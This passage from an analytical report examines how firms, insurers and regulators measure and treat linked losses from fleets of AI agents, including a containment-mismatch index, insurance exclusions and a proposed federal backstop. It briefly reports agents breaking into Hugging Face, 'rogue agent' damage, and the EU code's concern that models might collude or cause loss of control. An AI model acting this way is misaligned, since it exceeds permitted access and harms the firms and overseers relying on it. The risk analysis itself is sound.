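The fleet version of the index adds the agents' mismatches together, so spare capacity to cancel one agent's actions can hide a shortfall for another. Suppose that even in a crisis, the staff who review refunds could cancel $4 million more than the refund agents could pay out. The refund agents' mismatch is then −$4 million, and adding the purchasing agent's $3.2 million gives −$0.8 million, so the fleet appears safe. But the refund staff may have no authority to cancel purchase orders. A firm should therefore check each agent for a positive mismatch before relying on the total.

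### Estimating risk from indicators

Nagaraj and Lee also propose a top-down estimate that uses indicators of the fleet's condition instead of a detailed map of each agent. The indicators are the rate of attacks, the concentration of agents on the same models and tools, the average number of steps between human checks, the agents' total reach, the time since the last validation, the coverage of the controls, and how freely agents can message each other. Analysts would use regression on past incidents to find how these indicators relate to the fleet's worst losses, much as bank supervisors relate banks' losses to a few economic variables.

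A Herfindahl index, for example, could measure concentration by summing the squared shares of agents that use each model. It is 1 if all agents use the same model, 0.5 if they are split equally between two, and 0.25 if they are split equally among four. The index treats differently named models as fully different, so it understates concentration when those models make the same errors.

A lasting gap between the bottom-up and top-down estimates can reveal a missing route for harm, as described earlier. Nagaraj and Lee demonstrate this with simulated data. They calculate a fleet's true risk from three indicators with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.5, plus random noise with a variance of 0.09. If each indicator has a variance of 1, the three together contribute

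1² + 0.7² + 0.5² = 1.74.

The indicators therefore explain 1.74/1.83, or 95%, of the variance in risk. The researchers then add a hidden influence with a weight of 1.2, such as an unrecorded link between agents. This influence adds 1.44 to the variance, so the share the indicators explain falls to 1.74/3.27, or 53%.

In the simulation, the researchers knew the hidden influence was there. In a real fleet, a gap could also mean that the analysts fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, or that the incident records were poor. Analysts also cannot tell from a gap alone which route is missing. To test whether messages between agents explain it, they would have to compare several fleets or several arrangements of one fleet, because who can message whom usually stays the same within a fleet. They would then need to check the improved estimate against new incidents, since adding almost any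 indicator improves the fit to old ones.

Neither measure is calibrated. Nagaraj and Lee's simulations agree closely with their formulas, but this confirms only the algebra. Calibration is difficult because, as they point out, a firm may have had only one fleet-wide failure in its history, or none. For example, five years without such a failure would rule out only yearly probabilities above 45%, with 95% confidence.

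They recommend using expert estimates and testing how much the result changes when each estimate changes. In the earlier fleet of 100 deployments with a shared fault, the floor on ES per deployment depends on the fault's yearly probability. With the separate failures unchanged, the floor is $190,000 at a probability of 0.01%, $1.09 million at 0.1%, and $5.09 million at 0.5%. Experts could easily disagree about the probability by that much, so the measures are better for comparing two fleet designs than for setting a reserve.

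### What US fund holdings can and cannot show

Financial markets have much better records than AI fleets do. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the quarterly reports in which large investment managers disclose their US shareholdings, covering 99.5 million holdings and 10,957 managers from 2013 to 2024. The paper's best-known figure, that AI adoption amplifies extreme losses by 18% to 54%, comes from a model and was not measured in the holdings data.

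Meng and Chen did find that portfolios became somewhat more alike. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 0 if two managers have no holdings in common and 1 if they divide their money in the same way. Among managers with at least $500 million, average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 between then and the end of 2022. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. During the covid-19 crisis in mid-2020, average similarity briefly reached 0.131.

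Portfolios became more alike as AI spread, but the growth of index funds and of a few very large technology companies could also have caused this. The statistical test treats 38 successive quarters as independent observations, but portfolios change slowly, so the reported p-value of 0.002 overstates the evidence for a real shift.

Meng and Chen tried to separate the effect of AI from these other causes. They predicted each manager's similarity to the others from the product of two numbers, the share of its early portfolio in the 50 most widely held securities and the later average similarity of all the other managers. Neither number measures AI use, and a manager who already held popular shares would tend to become more like the others as they bought those shares, with or without AI. The pattern did persist among managers with no index-tracking investments, and similar tests based on blockchain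 and other unrelated topics found little. Meng and Chen call the evidence suggestive rather than definitive, which seems fair.

The amplification figure comes from a feedback loop. AI investors receive similar signals and trade in the same direction, which moves prices away from companies' underlying values. The change in prices then alters those values, for example by making it harder for a company to borrow, and AI systems learn from the new prices. In the model, extreme losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r), where

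r = φρβ/λ′.

| Input | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | Share of investors using AI | 0.70 | Inferred from the trend in portfolio similarity |
| ρ | Similarity of AI investors' signals | 0.60 | Returns vary 36% less among AI investors than among others |
| β | Effect of prices on underlying values | 0.28 | How long gaps between price and estimated value last |
| λ′ | Effect of trades on prices | None stated in the main text | Derived within the model |

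The value of ρ depends on the assumptions that AI investors' returns vary less because they share signals, and that their individual errors are otherwise as large as other investors' errors. In the model, the unshared part of the variance is 1 − ρ², so setting it to 0.64 gives ρ = 0.6. Similar portfolios could also make returns vary less, even if the signals were independent.

The most important input is β, because the model has no amplification when β is zero, however similar the investors are. Meng and Chen acknowledge that β is the least directly identified input. Gaps between price and value can last because prices affect companies or because investors learn slowly, and the estimate of β does not separate these two causes.

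The result also depends on λ′. Multiplying the other three inputs gives 0.118, so λ′ must be between about 0.34 and 0.78 to produce the published range. At λ′ = 1 the amplification would be 13%, and at 0.2 it would be 143%. λ′ is a change in price per unit of trading, so counting trades in thousands of shares instead of single shares would make it a thousand times larger. Unless the units are fixed in some meaningful way, neither r nor the amplification has a definite value.

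The paper's explanation of λ′ is also inconsistent. It defines the closely related λ as the inverse of market depth, so a lower λ means a deeper market, in which each trade moves prices less. But it describes the fall in λ as an erosion of depth and concludes that amplification grows. Amplification could still grow if investors trade more heavily in deeper markets, but a lower λ would by itself reduce it.

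Meng and Chen make clear that the paper's minute-by-minute figures for market crashes are also simulated by the model, including a rise in correlation between assets from 0.72 in 2010 to 0.88 in 2024. Quarterly holdings cannot show how investors trade during a crash that lasts minutes. The data therefore support a modest increase in similarity, which could make compounding losses more likely, but they do not justify raising a firm's estimated tail losses by 18% or 54%.

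### Measuring the missing numbers

A firm can measure some of the missing inputs by fault injection, as in the earlier test where the wholesaler gives its purchasing agent false stock counts. If the error reaches the payments agent 15% of the time, the firm would need about 540 trials to estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points. The measured rate could replace a guess in a Markov chain, an expert's score in a risk assessment or one of the links used to calculate R.

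Measuring a rare response to the same relative accuracy takes many more trials, about 96,000 for a rate of 0.1%. The method shows only what happens after a fault, so the firm also needs incident records, preferably from many firms, to estimate how often faults occur.

Tests under stress are especially useful because ordinary records may contain no crisis. Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that agents defer more to each other under stress. They suggest testing this by giving agents less time, conflicting information or instructions that increase the penalty for being wrong alone, then measuring deference. The wholesaler could test its staff by sending them ten times the usual number of suspicious orders and counting how many they cancel in time, which would give a value of c for the mismatch index. Meng and Chen recommend quarterly AI "fire drills" for financial firms, which could include such a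 test.

For a firm like the wholesaler, the most practical starting point is probably to list the routes to harm, then simulate the few that could cause losses it could not survive. With little extra effort, the firm could also use the mismatch index to check whether human reviewers could cope in a crisis. The regression on indicators would have to wait until several firms pooled their incident records.

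| Method | Data needed | Output | Tail risks | Compounding failures | Cascades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with a copula | A loss distribution for each stage and the dependence between stages | Loss distribution, VaR and ES | Yes, if the assumed tails are right | Yes, but a Gaussian copula understates joint extremes | No direction of cause |
| Simulation with a Markov chain | Probabilities of moving between states and the losses in each | Loss distribution, VaR and ES | Yes, if the model includes rare severe states | Only if the analyst adds shared causes | Yes, in the order of the stages |
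| Probabilistic risk assessment | Expert judgment, test results and past incidents | Scored scenarios and a report card | Yes, in broad bands | Optional | Yes, for routes that assessors think of |
| Containment-mismatch index | Each agent's permissions and controls, and how both change in a crisis | Excess of possible harm over containment | Yes, with a separate limit for irreversible harm | Yes, through shared crisis conditions | No, needs a separate estimate of R |
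| Regression on indicators | Incident records from many fleets or periods | Estimate of the fleet's worst losses | Only if the records include extreme losses | Included in the total, but not separately | Included in the total, but not separately |
| Fund holdings | Managers' quarterly portfolios | Similarity between portfolios | No | Shows shared exposure, but not losses | No |
| Fault injection | A realistic test copy of the fleet | Probability that a fault spreads, and the damage it does | Poor for rare responses | Yes, for the shared faults it tests | Yes, for the faults it tests |

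## How do insurers and regulators treat these risks today?

Insurers have a direct financial reason to notice when losses are linked. An insurer that overlooks a shared cause can charge too little for years and then face thousands of claims in one week. Regulators, who don't pay those claims, can make firms prepare for them.

### Cover that nobody priced

Insurers wrote most of today's business policies before companies used AI agents. These policies neither mention nor exclude AI, and the industry calls the resulting protection silent cover. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent signs a ruinous contract, the firm might claim under its professional errors, cyber or directors' liability policy. The firm and its insurers may not know which policy pays until a court decides.

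*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the broker Aon that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. The estimate can only be rough, because many insurers don't ask customers about AI and so don't know their own exposure. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents, and the co-authors include staff of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

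In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's of London market, nearly half the underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Underwriters may have chosen better-run customers, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap. The Lloyd's association that ran the survey warned that most answers were based on opinion rather than data, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the US think tank CSIS.

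Customers who rely on silent cover can also find that they aren't covered. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised companies to check how their insurance policies define "user", CSIS reports. If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover damage by a rogue agent.

### Exclusions

Many insurers are now excluding AI risks from their standard policies. Verisk, whose subsidiary writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. They let insurers refuse general liability claims for injury, property damage and advertising harm. W. R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's unproven allegation could be enough to remove cover.

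More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April, according to CSIS. The companies include Chubb, Travelers and AIG. Approval lets an insurer exclude AI but does not require it to, and AIG has said it has no current plans to do so. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

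Kevin Kalinich, who heads Aon's work on intangible assets, gave the main reason in an interview with the *Financial Times* in November 2025. He said insurers could bear a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI supplier's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". A policy limit caps the size of each claim but not the number of claims. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with limits of $50 million, and each customer has a 1% yearly chance of a loss at the limit. The insurer expects to pay $500 million a year. If a faulty model update causes such a loss at 100 of these customers, the insurer owes $5 billion at once.

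A blanket exclusion removes coverage for isolated failures as well as linked ones. Trout and colleagues recommend a narrower exclusion for losses that start in the supplier's foundation model. If an insurer covered every loss from the earlier fleet of 100 deployments with a shared fault, adding this exclusion would lower its expected payments only from $10 million to $9 million a year, but would cut its 99% expected shortfall from about $139 million to about $43 million. The insured firm would then bear the rare $1 billion loss.

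The narrower exclusion is also hard to apply. If an agent pays bills on the wrong dates, the fault could lie in the foundation model, the vendor's instructions to it or the firm's own data. An investigator may have to rerun the same prompts on the bare model and compare the results, which is possible only if the firm kept detailed logs. Without those logs, the insurer and the firm end up disputing the cause of the error during the claim instead of the wording of the policy.

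### One event or thirty?

Policies often apply deductibles and limits to each event, so the payout can depend on how the insurer counts failures. If a bad update makes thirty deployments fail under a policy with a $250,000 deductible and a $2 million limit for each event, the insurer could count one event or thirty.

| Cost of each failure | Insurer pays if this is one event | Insurer pays if these are thirty events |
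|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $2 million | $0 |
| $1 million | $2 million | $22.5 million |

Counting several small failures as one event benefits the customer when no single failure exceeds the deductible, while counting large failures as one event benefits the insurer. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on New York's Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI policies specify what links failures into one event, such as a single faulty dataset. They leave open how policies should treat harm that emerges from many agents reacting to each other, which may have no single fault behind it.

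### What the new products cover

Some insurers now sell explicit cover for AI errors, though the market is small. Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018. It agrees a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the system misses the target. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer for failures that include false statements by AI, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added AI wording to seven kinds of policy.

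Insurance terms often leave out firms that depend on someone else's model. AXA XL's extension to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not users of outside services such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an underwriter can inspect a model's data and testing only if the customer controls them.

A customer is also unlikely to recover much from the supplier. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other suppliers use similar terms, except for copyright and similar claims. If the wholesaler pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses $3 million because of an update, it can recover at most $200,000. The suppliers have little insurance themselves. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks in 2025, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds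 to settle a copyright case.

### Fifty-five threats and 26 insurance items

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole insurance market by comparing each of 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items: 14 products that explicitly cover AI, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations using public material.

| Position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
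|---|---|---|
| Explicitly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | – |

The 52.7% is a generous estimate of cover. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and they warn that the figure would probably be much lower if it were based on the actual contracts. They also gave a start-up's product the same weight as a standard exclusion that any US insurer can adopt. They coded AIUC's policy as covering 44 threats but Verisk's exclusions as removing only three, because they counted only threats that the public wording directly captured.

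In an analysis adapted from work by Aon, the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight main types of business insurance and found that 90 of the 112 combinations were excluded. Leung and colleagues reached a very different result because they included specialist AI products. A company can buy cover for many AI failures, but its existing policies probably don't provide it.

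Leung and colleagues identify dependence on a few foundation models as the only new kind of insurance problem on their list. They judge that this risk clearly fails three of the six conditions for insurability: losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no clear limit, and customers would not pay a premium large enough to cover it. The other three conditions are less of a problem because failures are still random, their probability can be partly assessed, and customers can't cause them on purpose. No product on the list covers such losses across many customers at once.

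Hallucination, by contrast, meets all six conditions in their assessment. But their examples of the shared risk include a faulty update that makes a model hallucinate on certain questions. A false statement that is insurable in one deployment can therefore be uninsurable when a shared fault produces it in a thousand. An underwriter who assesses each customer separately would not see the difference.

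### The $100 billion scenario

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. They argue that after such a disaster, insurers would withdraw cover, companies would stop using AI and investors would pull out. They did not calculate the $100 billion with a model of AI losses. For the wider damage, they cite two cyberattack scenarios that the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published in 2014 and 2015, and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

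The comparison with 2001 only partly supports the estimate. By their figures, in 2026 dollars, the deaths and destroyed property cost about $56 billion, and the total including lost output was about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. A loss of $2 trillion after $100 billion of direct damage would be 20 times as much. The multiplier could be larger for AI because AI investment now supports much of US growth, but that is a further assumption.

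The scenario also has no assigned probability. The expected direct loss is $1 billion a year if the annual chance is 1%, but $10 million if it is 1 in 10,000. An insurer could use the scenario in a stress test to see whether it would survive, but not to set a premium. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, calls the scenario "a risk scenario, not a forecast".

Critics in the industry also point out that AIUC profits if companies buy more AI insurance, as Rosanes reports. Rune Kvist of AIUC told Fortune (2025) that he expected a $500 billion market for insuring AI agents. AIUC's interest in sales is a good reason to distrust that unexplained round number, but a weaker reason to distrust the report's other claims, some of which hardly help sales. For example, Trout and colleagues write that the risk of linked AI losses currently seems low or manageable through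 exclusions, although they expect this to change quickly. Allianz, which is much larger and less dependent on AI cover, takes a calmer view in *AI Risk*, noting in the full title that losses still lag behind.

### Who should pay for the largest losses?

Leung and colleagues compare six ways to deal with failures of a shared foundation model, ordered by when they expect each to develop.

| Arrangement | How it could help | Main difficulty |
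|---|---|---|
| Compensation promised by model suppliers | Pays some copyright and output claims | Suppliers refuse open-ended liability |
| More than one model per customer | Reduces dependence on one supplier | The second model has to be a real substitute |
| Insurers owned by their customers | Members bear ordinary losses and buy cover for extreme ones | Members need similar risks |
| A reinsurance pool | Insurers share linked claims | It is hard to define who belongs |
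| Catastrophe bonds | Investors bear extreme losses | Nobody has agreed what event should trigger payment |
| A government backstop | The state pays when private capital runs out | It gives the strongest incentive to take risks |

Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified event occurs, are hard to apply to AI because choosing that event, the trigger, is a serious problem. An investor can check whether a model was offline for six hours, but such an outage may do little damage. A subtle error the model makes in contracts could cost far more without any outage.

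CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop and introduce it in stages. The government would reinsure officially certified AI catastrophes after the industry had paid losses up to a set level. CSIS would start with a national incident database, because insurers can't price any layer of coverage without data on how often failures happen and what they cost.

The proposal draws on two US precedents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, and the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion before the government pays. Trout and colleagues consider the terrorism programme that followed the 2001 attacks closer to a subsidy, and cite evidence that it made insured companies less careful. CSIS also notes that the nuclear scheme covers roughly a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator.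 AI models run inside millions of business processes, so officials would struggle to decide which losses belonged to a certified catastrophe.

The strongest argument against a backstop is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the cost. In the earlier fleet example, suppose the government pays any loss above $100 million. If the firm uses one foundation model, it has a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss and pays the first $100 million, so its expected cost is $100,000 a year. If it divides its deployments between two models with independent faults, it has about a 0.2% chance of a $500 million loss and still pays the first $100 million, so its expected cost doubles to about $200,000. The backstop therefore gives the firm a financial reason to depend on one model, even though using two would halve the size of the usual disaster without changing the total expected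 loss.

A government could correct this by charging more to firms that depend on one model. Supporters of a backstop can also argue that the state would probably have to help after a large enough disaster anyway, and that by committing in advance it can demand premiums and safety measures in return. This argument supports a backstop with such conditions, but gives little support to one that simply covers the losses.

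### Financial supervisors

Financial supervisors worry more that many firms will make the same decision at the same time. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from major economies, listed correlated market behaviour and reliance on a few technology suppliers among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. Earlier that year the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, warned that widespread use of the same algorithms could worsen herding, bank runs and forced sales.

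In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many lenders to misjudge the same risk, which would be a compounding failure. It said AI traders could also take similar positions and sell together under stress, and falling prices could then force further sales, as in a cascade. In December 2025 scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, also warned that similar models could produce similar exposures and reactions. They suggested remedies including trading halts and changes to capital and liquidity rules.

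All four assessments are qualitative. They explain how linked failures could happen but give no loss distribution, so a bank could not use them to decide how much more capital to hold. According to CSIS, the International Monetary Fund was firmer about a related danger in May 2026, warning that AI-driven cyberattacks had become a threat to financial stability.

None of the four bodies appears to have published a stress test of correlated AI behaviour. That is unsurprising for the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements, which do not test individual banks. The European Systemic Risk Board writes scenarios for tests that other EU authorities run. The Bank of England runs stress tests, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee has urged it to include AI in them. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues repeated that call and asked the Bank to begin developing scenarios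 for linked AI losses. They want each scenario to define the event, trace how losses spread and estimate the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years.

### What the EU means by systemic risk

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from financial supervisors. In the Act, the term means a risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, because of the models' reach or harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The law presumes that a model is this advanced if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate others. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

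A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Under the code, developers must look for a range of risks and always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code lists compounding and cascading effects among the features that can make a risk systemic, and it tells developers to consider whether a model might collude or coordinate badly with other AI systems.

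The code therefore partly covers failures across several agents, but each developer assesses its own model. Nobody has a duty under the code to assess the wholesaler's whole fleet, which may combine agents from ten vendors with the firm's own payment software. The date error may also fall outside the legal definition, which requires a risk to be specific to a model's most advanced capabilities. A simple mistake in reading dates arguably is not, even though it could disrupt thousands of businesses and is the kind of failure insurers would worry about.

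The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, also mostly apply to one system at a time. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These rules will require companies to report serious incidents, which could help measure shared failures. But Trout and colleagues expect much of this information to be available only to the authorities, so insurers may not be able to use it.

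### Who underweights the risk?

Insurers that still provide silent cover most clearly underweight these risks, because they do not charge specifically for AI failures, whether isolated or linked. Insurers that exclude AI are avoiding the risk, and some may be too cautious, since recorded losses remain small. Specialist insurers price isolated failures, with limits in the tens of millions of dollars, but mostly avoid covering the failure of a shared model. Financial supervisors recognise the risk of a shared model failing but have not yet measured it. The EU's rules concentrate on extreme misuse and loss of control.

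The insurance market therefore only partly supports the claim that institutions underweight linked failures. Insurers have often recognised the problem and declined to cover it. Their customers keep the risk instead, and a firm that adds up its insured losses without checking the exclusions could leave its largest possible loss out of the total.
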